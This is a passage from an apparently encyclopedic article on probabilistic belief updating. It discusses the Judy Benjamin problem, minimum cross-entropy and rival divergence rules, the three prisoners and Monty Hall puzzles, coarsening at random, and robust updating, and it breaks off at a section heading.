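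When Judy knows nothing about the officer's reasons, McCutcheon would have her average over the possible explanations for the message. In the extreme case, where the officer's evidence has eliminated the Red Second Company area, the probability of Red should then end up somewhere between 1/3 and 1/2. It should stay above 1/3 because the evidence has eliminated neither of the other two areas. The Red headquarters area is smaller than Blue, so evidence would more easily have eliminated it if Judy were somewhere else. The fact that it was not eliminated is therefore stronger evidence for it than the same fact is for Blue, and Blue, which began twice as likely as the Red headquarters area, should lose some of its lead. McCutcheon does not give an exact figure and doubts that there is a single correct one.

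### Lukits's counting argument

Lukits argued in 2014 that intuition, examined carefully, favours the minimum cross-entropy rule. Defenders of the popular answer assume that the odds within Red are independent of whether Judy is in Red. Lukits tried to avoid this assumption by counting.

We can divide the map into many equal rectangles, half of them Blue and a quarter in each Red area. Each collection with three times as many rectangles from the Red headquarters area as from the Red Second Company area represents one way of narrowing down where the patrol might be. If all these collections are equally likely, what share of a collection is Blue on average?

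Since the constraint doesn't apply to Blue, a typical collection contains half of the Blue rectangles. Within Red, a typical collection that meets the constraint contains about 61% of the headquarters rectangles and 20% of the Second Company ones, or about 41% of Red as a whole. Far fewer collections contain 75% and 25%, which would make the Red total 50%. So Blue makes up about 0.55 of a typical collection. As the required ratio of headquarters to Second Company grows, Blue's share approaches 2/3, the value that conditioning gives.

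This shows that the rise in the probability of Blue needn't be wishful thinking, since an even-handed count can produce it. It doesn't support the rule's exact answer, because the count gives 0.55 and the rule gives 0.533. The count also treats all admissible collections as equally likely, which is a substantial assumption about how the officer's information came about. Grove and Halpern instead make a uniformity assumption about the officer's probabilities for the four areas, and get exactly 1/2. *Deliberation, Learning Conditional Probability, and Risk* argues that the story is too under-specified to settle which of these models describes Judy's situation.

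The philosopher Anubav Vasudevan gives a different account of what Judy assumes if she follows the rule. As McCutcheon (2019) summarises it in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, she charitably supposes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant. That assumption is questionable in van Fraassen's 1987 version of the story, because the radio goes dead before the officer has finished speaking.

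## Other ways to update on a conditional probability

Judy can accept the officer's figure of 3/4 without accepting the probability of 0.467 that the minimum cross-entropy rule then gives Red. Many other rules also agree with conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, and most of them give Red a different probability.

### Other measures of distance

*A problem for relative information minimizers, continued* (van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman, 1986) compares minimum cross-entropy with two rules that minimise other measures of the change from prior to posterior. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) reports that all three rules agree with Jeffrey's rule and seem equally cautious, yet each gives Judy a different probability for Red. Douven and Romeijn note that none of the three keeps it at 1/2. So even someone who agrees that the probability of Red should fall needs a further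 reason to think it should fall to 0.467, the minimum cross-entropy value.

Eva and colleagues show that there are many more than three measures to choose from. Every measure in Csiszar's family of f-divergences leads to Jeffrey's rule when the new information is about a partition. For Judy, all of them keep the two Blue areas equally likely and make the Red headquarters area three times as likely as the Red Second Company area. They differ only in the total probability they give the Blue areas.

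To compare them, we can multiply the prior probability of the Red headquarters area by 3, that of the Red Second Company area by 1 and that of each Blue area by some number b, then rescale. Red's new probability is 4/(4 + 2b). For the measures in the table, b is an average of 3 and 1, with weights 3/4 and 1/4. Chi-squared, the sum of (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x), uses the arithmetic mean, relative entropy uses the geometric mean, and relative entropy with its arguments swapped uses the harmonic mean.

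| Rule for q = 3/4 | b | Red | Red headquarters | Red Second Company | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 2.50 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.556 |
| Minimum cross-entropy, D(Q,P) | 2.28 | 0.467 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.533 |
| Square-root rule | 2.14 | 0.483 | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.517 |
| Swapped relative entropy, D(P,Q) | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Swapped chi-squared | 1.73 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.134 | 0.464 |

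Williams's argument from the extreme case gives no reason to prefer one of the first three rules in the table over the others, because all three take the probability of Red to 1/3 as q approaches 1. The last row shows that Red can also rise. Eva and colleagues mention that some f-divergences have this effect but describe them as mathematically complex. Swapped chi-squared is quite simple, but it is hard to imagine anyone adopting it, since it would raise Red to about 0.83 if the officer's figure were 0.99.

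### Swapping the arguments of relative entropy

Judy could also minimise D(P,Q) instead of D(Q,P). The quantity splits into a part between the territories and a part within them, as before, but now the old probabilities supply the weights. With r for the new probability of Red, and the Blue areas still equally likely,

D(P,Q) = ½ log( ½ / r ) + ½ log( ½ / (1 − r) ) + ½ K′,

where K′ is the relative entropy of Judy's old opinion about where she is within Red to her new one. For q = 3/4 it is about 0.144. In D(Q,P) the corresponding term was rK, so Judy could reduce it by lowering r. Here the officer's figure fixes K′, and its weight is the old 1/2, so r does not affect the last term at all. The first two terms are a relative entropy between two distributions over Red and Blue, which is smallest, at zero, when r is 1/2.

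The same argument works for any prior and any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the rule never changes the probability of Red. Grove and Halpern's objection to reports that all shift Judy's probability of Red in the same direction therefore doesn't apply to this rule.

This rule is weakest at q = 1, where the officer has ruled out an area and D(P,Q) is infinite for every distribution Judy could adopt. Eva and colleagues use conditioning there, which lowers the probability of Red to 1/3. They defend the jump by pointing out that only q = 1 rules out an area in Red. That is true, but it hardly explains the size of the jump. At q = 0.999, the Red Second Company area has already lost nearly all its probability, and the rule gives all the lost probability to the Red headquarters area. At q = 1, conditioning shares it equally among the three remaining areas.

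### Jeffrey's rule with three cells

Many philosophers had taken Judy's problem to show that neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule could handle some reasonable changes of opinion. Douven and Romeijn argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle Judy's case by using three cells: Blue, the Red headquarters area and the Red Second Company area.

Jeffrey's rule needs a new probability for each cell, but the officer gave only the odds between two of them. Judy can supply the rest by judging that nothing she heard bears on whether she is in Red. Red then stays at 1/2, so Blue gets 1/2 and the two Red cells get 3/8 and 1/8. Jeffrey's rule keeps the old even split within Blue.

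Douven and Romeijn build on a rule that Richard Bradley proposed in 2005 and called Adams conditioning. Suppose an agent changes the probabilities of B₁, B₂ and so on given A. The new probability of any event C is then

Q(C) = P(C and not A) + P(A) × sum over i of Q(Bᵢ given A) P(C given A and Bᵢ).

The formula uses the old probability of A, so the rule keeps that probability fixed, and the result is always the same as that of minimising D(P,Q). An agent can treat the fixed probability of A as an input to Jeffrey's rule, or as a condition that must hold before using Adams conditioning. Douven and Romeijn think the choice matters little. Either way, the agent has to judge from the context that A is unaffected.

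It isn't always right. After the inspector's remark, Kate should keep her low probability that Henry shot the jeweller and lower her probability that he was the robber. For such cases, Douven and Romeijn add weights to the square-root rule. The agent minimises the sum over x of w(x) (√P(x) − √Q(x))², where w(x) is large for probabilities that the agent is reluctant to change.

We can read their numerical example as being about Henry. Kate starts with a probability of 0.8 that he was the robber, 0.2 that he was the gunman, and 0.1 that he was both. She then learns that if he was the robber, the odds are 3 to 1 that he was also the gunman. With equal weights, the probability that he was the gunman rises to about 0.68, and the probability that he was the robber falls only to 0.71. If the two possibilities in which he is the gunman have a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, the probability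 that he was the gunman stays at about 0.2, and the probability that he was the robber falls to about 0.14.

The weights let the rule fit almost any case, but Douven and Romeijn have no method for setting them, so the rule alone does not settle what Kate should believe. They compare setting the weights to judging how a glimpse of a cloth in poor light should change one's opinion of its colour, and suggest that it may be a matter of skill.

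### An argument from accuracy

Eva and colleagues want one procedure for every case. They assume that agents should agree with Jeffrey's rule where it applies, which rules out some measures, including least squares. In an example Benjamin Levinstein devised in 2012, someone is nearly sure that a hidden car is red and nearly sure that there are no ghosts, and considers the two matters independent. Under least squares, this person could glimpse the car, see that it isn't red, and end up about 50% confident in ghosts.

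To choose among the remaining f-divergences, Eva and colleagues add a second norm. Of all the opinions the news allows, the agent should adopt the one with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated using the old probabilities. The inaccuracy measure must be a strictly proper score, meaning that agents always expect their own current probabilities to be more accurate than any others.

Every such score produces a Bregman divergence, a member of Csiszar's other family. Agreement with Jeffrey's rule suggests using an f-divergence. Relative entropy is the only measure in both families, and it takes the form D(P,Q) here because the old probabilities are the weights. The matching score is the logarithmic one, −log Q(x), where x is the truth. Judy's expected score under her old probabilities is about 1.458 if Red stays at 1/2 and 1.460 if she follows the minimum cross-entropy rule.

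The order of the arguments matters here. In a version of Eva, Hartmann and Rad's paper that was in proof, the same line of thought was used to try to justify the opposite answer, minimising D(Q,P). McCutcheon (2019) criticised that version in *Eva, Hartmann and Rad on Kullback-Leibler Minimization*, and Eva and colleagues credit McCutcheon with correcting the error.

This argument may not persuade someone who dislikes the logarithmic score, though Eva and colleagues reply that they derive the score from the two norms and don't assume it. A more serious worry is that the argument uses the old probabilities to judge the new ones. By Judy's old probabilities, her old opinion has the best expected score, 1.386, and every opinion the officer's report allows has a worse one. It isn't obvious why she should choose her new opinion using one she now knows to be mistaken. The norm also fails at q =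 1, where every allowed opinion has an infinite expected score, so conditioning needs a separate justification.

### Interpreting the news and updating on it

According to Eva and colleagues, much of the dispute comes from failing to separate two tasks. The agent first has to interpret a remark by working out what constraints it puts on the new probabilities. The agent then updates on those constraints, and should always do so in the same way. Eva and colleagues use the context to determine the constraints, whereas Douven and Romeijn would use it to determine the measure of distance.

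They apply this to Sarah and the hotel. Marian would hardly say that rain rules out sundowners unless she knew of something that would keep the two of them from sitting inside. So Sarah should add such an obstacle to her list of possibilities, and she would have thought it independent of the weather. Suppose she gave it a probability of 0.1. Then rain with an obstacle had a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and an obstacle without rain had a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. When she conditions on the obstacle as well as on Marian's remark, the probability of rain is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, the same as before.

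Eva and colleagues' treatment of another example works less well. Harry sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He doubts that she passed a recent exam. Then Tom tells him that if Sue passed, her father will take her skiing, and Harry becomes more confident that she passed. They have Harry condition on the outfit and on Tom's remark, and show that the probability of a pass goes up. But, as they say, the rise comes from the outfit. Suppose Harry initially gave a pass a probability of 0.2, a ski trip 0.3 if she passed and 0.05 if she didn't, and buying an outfit 0.5 with a trip and 0.01 without one. Seeing the outfit would raise the probability of a pass to about 0.53, and Tom's remark would then lower it to 0.52.

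In the story, Harry changes his mind when Tom speaks. This result requires an entry in Harry's list for a promise by Sue's father, just as Sarah needed one for the obstacle. Harry then learns of the promise from Tom's remark, and the promise makes the outfit a sign that Sue passed.

For conditionals that are less than certain, Eva and colleagues imagine a scientist who learns that one of her hypotheses makes an experimental result much more likely than she had thought. If she already expected the result, she should become more confident in the hypothesis. If she expected it not to occur, she should become less confident, and if she had no view, her confidence should not change. Their general strategy is to add a constraint before updating on a higher probability for B given A. The probability of A must rise if B's was above 1/2, fall if it was below 1/2, and stay the same if it was exactly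 1/2. In a variant, the probability of A stays the same whenever B's was within some band around 1/2.

Judy gave probability 1/2 to being in a headquarters area of either side, so the strategy leaves the probability of Red at 1/2. For Lena, minimising D(P,Q) without the added constraint would leave the probability of her hypothesis unchanged, and the constraint requires only that it rise. A smaller rise always gives a lower D(P,Q), so there is no minimum, and the strategy does not determine how far the probability should rise.

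### Adding Red as a constraint

A defender of minimum cross-entropy can use the distinction between interpreting a report and updating on it. If Judy believes that the report has no bearing on whether she is in Red, her constraints are that the Red headquarters area has probability 3/4 given Red and that Red has probability 1/2. The rule then gives the popular answer. Eva and colleagues prove that every f-divergence gives the same result once the agent adds the constraint on the probability of Red.

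Eva and colleagues also think that Judy may have been told this, since the officer begins by saying that he can't be sure where she is. That reading is generous, because an officer who gave Red a probability of 0.467 could not be sure either. They suspect that most people would want Red to stay at 1/2 even if the officer had left out that remark.

This corrects the rule's result, but only because Judy supplies the probability of Red herself. The officer's figure left that number open, and the rule was supposed to find it. Once she sets it to 1/2, all three cells of the partition have fixed probabilities, and the rule only has to keep the two Blue areas equal. If she had entered any other probability for Red, the rule would have returned that instead.

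A defender of minimum cross-entropy updating could point out that Jeffrey's rule also depends on the agent's judgement that rigidity holds. But if the agent adds no further constraints, minimizing cross-entropy gives rigidity in the candlelight example, which is usually what people want, and 0.467 in Judy's, which most people don't want. Judy would have to know already that 0.467 was wrong to correct it.

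Sarah's case suggests a better version of the reply. She judged that an obstacle at the hotel had nothing to do with the weather, and inferred from this that the probability of rain should stay at 0.3, rather than assuming that value from the start. So an agent need not know the answer in advance, provided they have some idea of how the conditional came to be true.

### Causal information

Daniel Hunter worked out a version of this for causes and effects in the 1980s, in response to an example now called Pearl's puzzle. Janzing (2021) retells it in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*. Three people, A, B and C, are invited to a party, and we first treat all eight combinations of guests as equally likely. We then learn that C will call the host and stay home if both of the others are coming. This rules out all three coming. If the remaining seven combinations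 are equally likely, the probability that A comes falls from 1/2 to 3/7. A and B also become dependent, because the probability that both come is 1/7 (about 0.143), while independence would require 9/49 (about 0.184).

It is odd that a fact about C's habits should make A less likely to come, since A decides without consulting C. Hunter solved this in 1989 by representing such information as a constraint on counterfactuals, which describe what C would do in each situation. There are four situations, depending on whether A and B come, so C has 16 possible policies. If the policies are equally likely and independent of A and B, learning that C stays at home when both come eliminates half of the policies and leaves the probabilities for A and B unchanged.

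*Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) reports that Hunter showed minimum cross-entropy updating handles causal information correctly when the agent states it in this way. He also remarked that in certain cases an agent can get the same result by keeping the probabilities of the causes at their prior values and then applying the rule. This is the same added constraint as before, but here the causal information gives a reason for it.

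Judy's problem takes the same form if, as before, the army tossed a coin to choose between Red and Blue, and the officer's figure describes where planes sent to Red drop their passengers. Judy then has four possibilities, which combine how the coin fell with where a plane to Red would have dropped her. If she assigns probability 3/4 to "a plane to Red would have dropped me over the headquarters area", the rule leaves the probability of Red at 1/2. If she instead assigns 3/4 to being in the headquarters area given that she is in Red, the rule lowers the probability of Red to 0.467. The prior and the figure are the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because she interprets the figure differently.

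Later writers have turned Hunter's remark into a general procedure. *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* determines the probabilities of each variable in turn, holding the earlier ones fixed. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) gives Williamson's reason for proceeding in causal order: taking account of an unobserved effect should not change an agent's beliefs. For example, if we know how often clouds bring rain, considering whether the road will be wet should not change the probability we assign to clouds.

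To use these methods, an agent must know that the information is causal and which way the causation runs. Janzing points out that if somebody who knows the guest list merely tells us that the three won't all be there, we can reasonably treat the seven combinations as equally likely. Judy often lacks this causal knowledge. Her radio has gone dead, so she can't find out whether the figure describes the army's drops or the result of a search. The rule still gives her 0.467, as it would if she had reason to think that Red had become less likely.

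### A set of answers

In *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, Huisman (2014) argues that the rational posterior in cases like Judy's is in general a family of probability distributions rather than a single one. The argument covers every kind of news for which people have used relative entropy, so an agent who hears that a die averages 4.5 would not have one exact probability for a six either.

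This avoids an arbitrary choice among 0.444, 0.467 and 0.5, but the result depends heavily on which distributions the family includes. If it includes every distribution that fits the officer's figure, the probability of Red can be anything from 0 to 1, and Judy loses her opinion about Red even though nothing he said contradicted it. The f-divergences give a narrower family, for which b lies between 1 and 3 and the probability of Red therefore lies between 0.4 and 2/3.

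Even with this narrower family, her opinion about Red would become vaguer whenever the officer gave a figure other than 1/2, 0 or 1. (At 0 and 1 every f-divergence agrees with conditioning, so Red gets exactly 1/3.) If she was sure that he would give some other figure, she could know before he spoke that her opinion would become vaguer. It is strange to expect information to make one's opinion vaguer whatever it turns out to be, and someone in her position might prefer not to hear the message.

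She would also find it harder to act. Suppose someone offers to sell her, for $45, a ticket that pays $100 if she is in Red. At a probability of 1/2 the ticket is worth $50 and she should buy it, but at 0.4 it is worth only $40. If she accepts only offers that are favorable under every distribution in her family, she turns this one down. Someone else then offers her $55 for a promise to pay $100 if she is in Red. She turns that down too, because at 2/3 the promise has an expected cost of about $67. If she had accepted both offers, the two $100 payments would have cancelled out and she would have made $10 wherever she was. She can avoid missing this gain by considering the offers together, but not if the first expires before the second arrives.

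## Unobserved choices about what to report: the three prisoners

The argument about Judy Benjamin has gone on for so long partly because nobody can list everything the officer might have said to her. An older puzzle about three prisoners has only two possible reports, so we can calculate exactly how the answer depends on how the informant chooses between them. The prisoner also learns an ordinary event, and in that case minimum cross-entropy updating gives the same result as conditioning, so any problem the puzzle raises affects both.

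### The jailer's choice

A jailer holds three prisoners, A, B and C. Two of them will die and one will go free. The jailer knows who will go free, but A does not and gives each prisoner a 1/3 chance. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He argues that he can't learn anything about his own chances from the answer, because at least one of B and C will die anyway. The jailer names B.

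If A conditions on the event that B will die, he and C remain equally likely to go free, and his own chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Minimum cross-entropy updating gives the same result when the constraint is that B's chance is 0. But the same reasoning would also have raised A's chance to 1/2 if the jailer had named C. A would therefore know before asking that his chance was going to rise, which the averaging requirement rules out.

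What the calculation leaves out is how the jailer chooses when he has a choice. If C is going free, the jailer must name B, and if B is going free, he must name C. Only if A is going free can he name either, and we can suppose that he then names B with probability p. The probability that A goes free and the jailer names B is p/3. The probability that C goes free and the jailer names B is 1/3. So after hearing "B", the chance that A goes free is

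(p/3) / (p/3 + 1/3) = p/(1 + p).

By the same reasoning, it is (1 − p)/(2 − p) after hearing "C".

| p | Probability that the jailer names B | A's chance after "B" | A's chance after "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.417 | 0.200 | 0.429 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3/4 | 0.583 | 0.429 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0 |

If the jailer tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, A was right that the answer would tell him nothing about his own fate. If the jailer avoids naming B whenever he can, hearing "B" means that A will die. The answer of 1/2 is correct only if the jailer always names B when he can. That jailer says "C" only when B is going free, so hearing "C" would mean that A will die. Therefore, 1/2 can't be the right answer to both reports, whatever rule the jailer follows.

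Prisoner A does not need to know p. He can average the values of p he considers possible, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, and put the result into the formula. That average is his probability that the jailer would name B if A is going free. If he has no reason to think that the jailer prefers one name to the other, the average is 1/2 and his chance stays at 1/3. This answer relies on an opinion about the jailer, but so does the answer of 1/2, which is right only if A is certain that p is 1.

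The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat, say door 3, and offers a switch to door 2. Door 1 corresponds to A, and the probability that the car is behind it is q/(1 + q), where q is the probability that the host opens door 3 when he could open either. This is 1/3 if he chooses at random and never more than 1/2, so switching can't reduce the contestant's chances.

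### Naive and extended spaces

In the three prisoners problem, the naive space has three worlds, one for each prisoner who might go free. The extended space, which Grünwald and Halpern call "sophisticated", has four pairs of a world and a report, because the jailer has a choice of report in only one world. They assume that reports are always true, which excludes pairs such as "B goes free and the jailer names B". The protocol specifies how likely the informant is to give each report in each world. The story gives the probabilities of the three worlds but not the protocol, so it does not determine the probabilities of the four pairs.

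In the extended space, "the jailer names B" is an event, and conditioning on it gives the right answer for whatever protocol the agent believes the jailer follows. In the naive space, the closest event is "B will die", which is also true in some cases where the jailer names C. Conditioning on "B will die" is therefore a mistake, whether the probabilities are degrees of belief or estimates from years of prison records.

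A defender of minimum cross-entropy can therefore say that A applied the rule to the wrong list of possibilities. Suppose A starts with the four pairs of freed prisoner and jailer's report equally likely, then imposes the constraint that each prisoner has a 1/3 chance of going free. Because the constraint fixes the probabilities of a partition, the update follows Jeffrey's rule and keeps the even split between the two reports the jailer could give if A is going free. Those two pairs get 1/6 each and the other two get 1/3 each. Conditioning on "the jailer names B" then gives A a chance of (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3), or 1/3. The reply is fair, but the even split came from the uniform starting point, not from any knowledge of how the jailer chooses whom to name.

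Extended spaces also have practical problems. Judy probably had no list of everything an officer might say before she called headquarters, and she could not have known what form the list should take until she heard him. Even the naive space can be too large. If each of 100 people may or may not have a disease, there are about 10³⁰ worlds, and the extended space multiplies that number by the number of possible reports. So it would be useful to know when an agent can safely ignore the reports and condition in the naive space.

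### Coarsening at random

The condition is that the informant is equally likely to give the report in every world compatible with it. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin found this condition in 1991 while studying incomplete or imprecise data. They called it coarsening at random, because a report such as "B will die" is a coarse description of the world.

Conditioning on the content of a report is right exactly when this holds. Take two worlds, w and v, that are both compatible with the report and had positive prior probability. By the definition of conditional probability,

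P(w given the report) / P(v given the report) = ( P(w) / P(v) ) × ( P(the report given w) / P(the report given v) ).

Naive conditioning gives probability zero to every world the report rules out, which is correct if reports are true, and keeps the ratio P(w)/P(v) for any two remaining worlds w and v. It is therefore correct if and only if the report is equally probable in every remaining world. Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997), in *Coarsening at random*, stated this equivalence in several forms. In one, the condition is that, given that the report is true, learning which world is actual would not change the probability of receiving it.

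The jailer is certain to say "B" if C is going free, so the condition holds for that report only if p is 1. It holds for "C" only if p is 0. Grünwald and Halpern also derive conditions for Jeffrey's rule and for other constraints, and these conditions are harder to satisfy.

The condition always holds when the possible reports do not overlap. Suppose A asks "Will B die?" and the jailer has to answer yes or no. Each world is compatible with only one answer, so the jailer gives that answer with probability 1 in every world where it is true. On hearing "yes", A should raise his chance of survival to 1/2. This satisfies the averaging requirement, because a "no" would have reduced his chance to 0. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every protocol only when the reports do not overlap.

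It can also hold for overlapping reports if the informant doesn't control which question gets answered. Suppose A tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ask about B or about C. "B will die" and "C will die" are both possible reports, as in the original puzzle, but each has probability 1/2 in every world where it is true, because the coin is independent of who goes free. If A asks about B and learns that B will die, 1/2 is again the right probability that A goes free.

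Grünwald and Halpern describe the general mechanism in terms of sensors. Each sensor divides the worlds into cells that do not overlap, and its reading shows which cell contains the actual world. If the sensor is chosen independently of the actual world, the procedure satisfies coarsening at random, even when the readings of different sensors overlap. One version of Monty Hall works this way. The host tosses a coin to decide whether to open door 2 or door 3, so he could reveal the car. If he reveals a goat, the contestant does equally well by staying or switching.

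### Why two overlapping reports break the condition

In the original puzzle the jailer can give only two reports, and both would be true if A goes free. The condition must therefore fail for at least one of them, and the same holds whenever there are exactly two possible reports, apart from some trivial cases.

Call the reports U and V. Assume that each is given with positive probability, and that the probability that both are true is strictly between 0 and 1. Then in some world with positive probability only one of them is true, say U. The informant must report U in that world, so by coarsening at random he must also report U in every world where both are true. He therefore never reports V in those worlds. Since he sometimes reports V, he must do so in worlds where only V is true. But coarsening at random then requires him to report V with the same positive probability in the worlds where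 both are true, which is a contradiction.

The cases where the overlap has probability 0 or 1 are trivial. If A were certain that he would die, the jailer would have no choice to make, and hearing "B" would tell A that C was going free. If A were certain that he would go free, neither name would change his beliefs.

With three reports there is a less trivial exception. Suppose the jailer is willing to name A as well as B and C, and always tosses a fair coin to choose which of the two condemned prisoners to name. Each name then has probability 1/2 in both of the worlds where it is true. On hearing "B", A should raise his estimate of his chance of going free to 1/2, partly because the jailer could have named A and did not. No set of sensors could produce this protocol, because no two of the three reports can belong to the same partition. The coin must also be fair, because if the jailer favours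 B over C when those two are going to die, no adjustment to his other choices can make the condition hold for all three names.

Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, prove that every protocol satisfying the condition works in roughly this way. The informant has one or more collections of reports. Within each collection, the same number of reports is true in every world, though some reports may count more than once. He picks a collection without regard to the world, then picks among its true reports with equal probability. A sensor is a collection in which exactly one report is true in each world. With more complicated collections, the informant must choose among the true reports with exactly equal probability, and the number of reports true in each world may have to grow exponentially with the number of worlds. Gill and Grünwald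 conclude that protocols which satisfy the condition without working like sensors will be very rare in practice.

### Why the reports can't test the assumption

An agent can never learn from an informant's reports alone that they violate coarsening at random. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that, for any finite list of worlds and reports and any frequencies of those reports, some combination of a prior and a protocol satisfies the condition and produces exactly those frequencies.

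Suppose an inspector collects records from many prisons with the same custom and finds that the jailers named B and C equally often. If each prisoner went free equally often, jailers who toss fair coins would produce this result, and the condition would fail. The records would look the same if A never went free and B and C went free equally often, but then the condition would hold. The inspector can tell these cases apart only by finding out who went free.

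Prisoner A is in a better position than the inspector because he starts with a probability of 1/3 for each prisoner, which is enough to rule out the condition. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the condition can always be reconciled with the reports, but sometimes only by giving probability 0 to worlds that the agent considers possible.

Statisticians nevertheless often rely on coarsening at random, partly because they often study people whose data are missing. Grünwald and Halpern adapt an example in which doctors measure patients' blood pressure before and after a course of treatment, and some patients drop out. For a patient who stays, the report is the change in blood pressure. For one who drops out, the report is compatible with any change. Coarsening at random requires the probability of dropping out to be the same whatever the change would have been.

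Suppose 100 patients start a trial, 60 finish, and 45 of those 60 have improved. If the condition holds, the dropouts are like the patients who stayed, and the treatment works for about 75% of people. If patients left because the treatment wasn't helping, it might have worked for none of the dropouts, and the figure would be 45%. If they left because they already felt better, it could be as high as 85%. The trial's records would be the same in all three cases.

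Robins (2015) states the theorem for missing data on the assumption that every patient has some chance of providing complete data. A larger trial would therefore give more precise estimates of how often each report occurs, but it would not help the doctors choose between 45%, 75% and 85%. They need other information, such as follow-up visits to some of the dropouts, or their own judgement. In one real study that Grünwald and Halpern mention, physicians thought the effect on dropouts was very different from the effect on patients who stayed. For such cases, Robins and other statisticians developed a method that uses the analyst's prior for how far the data depart from the condition.

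### Guarding against the worst protocol

If A has no opinion about the protocol, he might allow every value of p. His chance of going free could then be anything from 0 to 1/2, whether he hears "B" or "C". His opinion was exact before he asked, but it would become vague whatever the jailer said, as Judy's would if she kept a whole family of distributions.

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single answer that is safe under every protocol. They treat the update as a game between a quizmaster, who sees the truth and picks one of the true reports, and a contestant, who chooses in advance a forecast for each possible report. The quizmaster tries to make the contestant's expected loss as large as possible. They concede that informants are rarely so hostile. The reason for playing the game is that the contestant's best strategy guarantees a certain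 expected loss without any assumption about how the informant chooses.

For the prisoners, suppose that A's loss is the logarithmic one. Let x be his forecast that he goes free after hearing "B", and y his forecast after hearing "C". If he does go free, a hostile jailer gives the report with the lower forecast. So if x and y differ, A can reduce the higher one to match the lower. That doesn't increase his worst loss if he goes free, and it reduces his loss in one of the cases where he dies. The best forecasts are therefore equal, and his expected loss is

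(1/3)(−log x) + (2/3)(−log(1 − x)),

which is smallest when x is 1/3.

This forecast has an expected loss of about 0.637 under every protocol, compared with about 0.693 for a forecast of 1/2. But if A knew that the jailer always named B when possible, A could use the bottom row of the table to reduce his expected loss to about 0.462.

Van Ommen and colleagues give another example in which someone rolls a fair die and says either that the result is between one and four or that it is between three and six. If the roller says "between one and four", most people would give each of those numbers 1/4, but the robust answer gives one and two 1/3 each and three and four 1/6 each. Three and four also get 1/6 each if the roller says "between three and six", so their probabilities are the same after either report, just as A's chance is the same after either name. Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition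 reverse coarsening at random, because it exchanges the roles of worlds and reports. With the logarithmic loss, the protocol that meets this condition is the hardest for the contestant, provided that reports the quizmaster never uses meet one further requirement. When the possible reports don't overlap, the robust answer is ordinary conditioning.

The method still requires A to know which reports the jailer could have made, though not how often he would have made each one. If the jailer might have named A, the robust forecast after he says "B" is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Judy could not have known even the list of possible reports.

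The answer can also depend on how the agent measures loss. Suppose that C, if he goes free, is equally likely to go home or abroad, and that A must forecast this too. With the logarithmic loss, A's chance of going free is 1/3 after either name. With the Brier score, it is about 0.28 after "B" and 0.38 after "C". Van Ommen and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the loss, the answer doesn't depend on which loss is used when every report leaves at most two possibilities, or when every report rules out exactly one. The original puzzle fits both cases. They leave information that is not an event, such as an average, to future work, so the method is not yet an alternative to minimum cross-entropy for a die that averages 4.5.

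### Ignoring the report

Sometimes the best cautious policy is to act as if no report had arrived. The following example adapts one from Grünwald and Halpern's *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) to the prison. Suppose A has to predict whether he will die, which has probability 2/3, and loses 1 if he is wrong. He will hear whether the jailer is whistling, but has no idea how the whistling relates to his fate. If he ignores it and predicts that he will die, he is wrong 1/3 of the time. If he considers every possible relation and conditions each of them on the whistling, his chance of dying could be anything from 0 to 1. The most cautious prediction is then to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. He would do the same if he heard no whistling, so he does better by ignoring whether the jailer whistles.

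Grünwald and Halpern prove that if an agent knows the prior of the quantity it cares about, and one of the distributions it considers possible makes the report independent of that quantity, then no policy guarantees a lower expected loss than ignoring the report. Under that distribution, no policy can beat the best decision based on the prior. An agent that ignores the report makes that decision, and its expected loss is the same under every distribution it considers possible.

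The jailer's answer is an example of this. If he chooses by tossing a fair coin, the name he gives is independent of whether A goes free, and A can't rule out that he chooses this way. The best cautious policy for any decision that depends only on A's own fate is therefore to keep A's probability at 1/3. Keeping C's probability at 1/3 would be a mistake, because C's chance rises to 1/(1 + p) when the jailer names B, which is at least 1/2 under every protocol.

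For the same reason, the contestant in the Monty Hall problem should not ignore the open door. Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty for switching, so a contestant who ignores the host stays with door 1 and wins the car 1/3 of the time. A contestant who conditions on the open door under every possible protocol finds that the chance that the car is behind door 1 could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. The cautious choice is then to switch only about half the time, which wins the car about half the time. But the policy with the best guarantee is to always switch, which wins 2/3 of the time.

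A contestant who waits until door 3 is open to decide guards against a host who always opens door 3 when he can. If door 2 had been opened, the same contestant would have guarded against a host who always opens door 2 when he can. No host can have both habits. Grünwald and Halpern explain the difference by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie, who chooses the distribution either before or after the report arrives. Conditioning the distribution under every protocol on the report is the right policy against a bookie who chooses afterwards. But if the contestant just doesn't know the host's habits, those habits already existed when the host opened the door, so the contestant should choose a policy as if the bookie had to choose first.

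## Which reporting procedures justify each rule

The jailer reported an event, but many informants report probabilities, as Judy's officer did. Jeffrey's rule and minimum cross-entropy are meant for such reports. Grünwald and Halpern apply the same test to both rules that conditioning failed with the prisoners. They condition on the report in the extended space and check whether the rule gives the same answer when applied to the states alone.

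### Accurate reports

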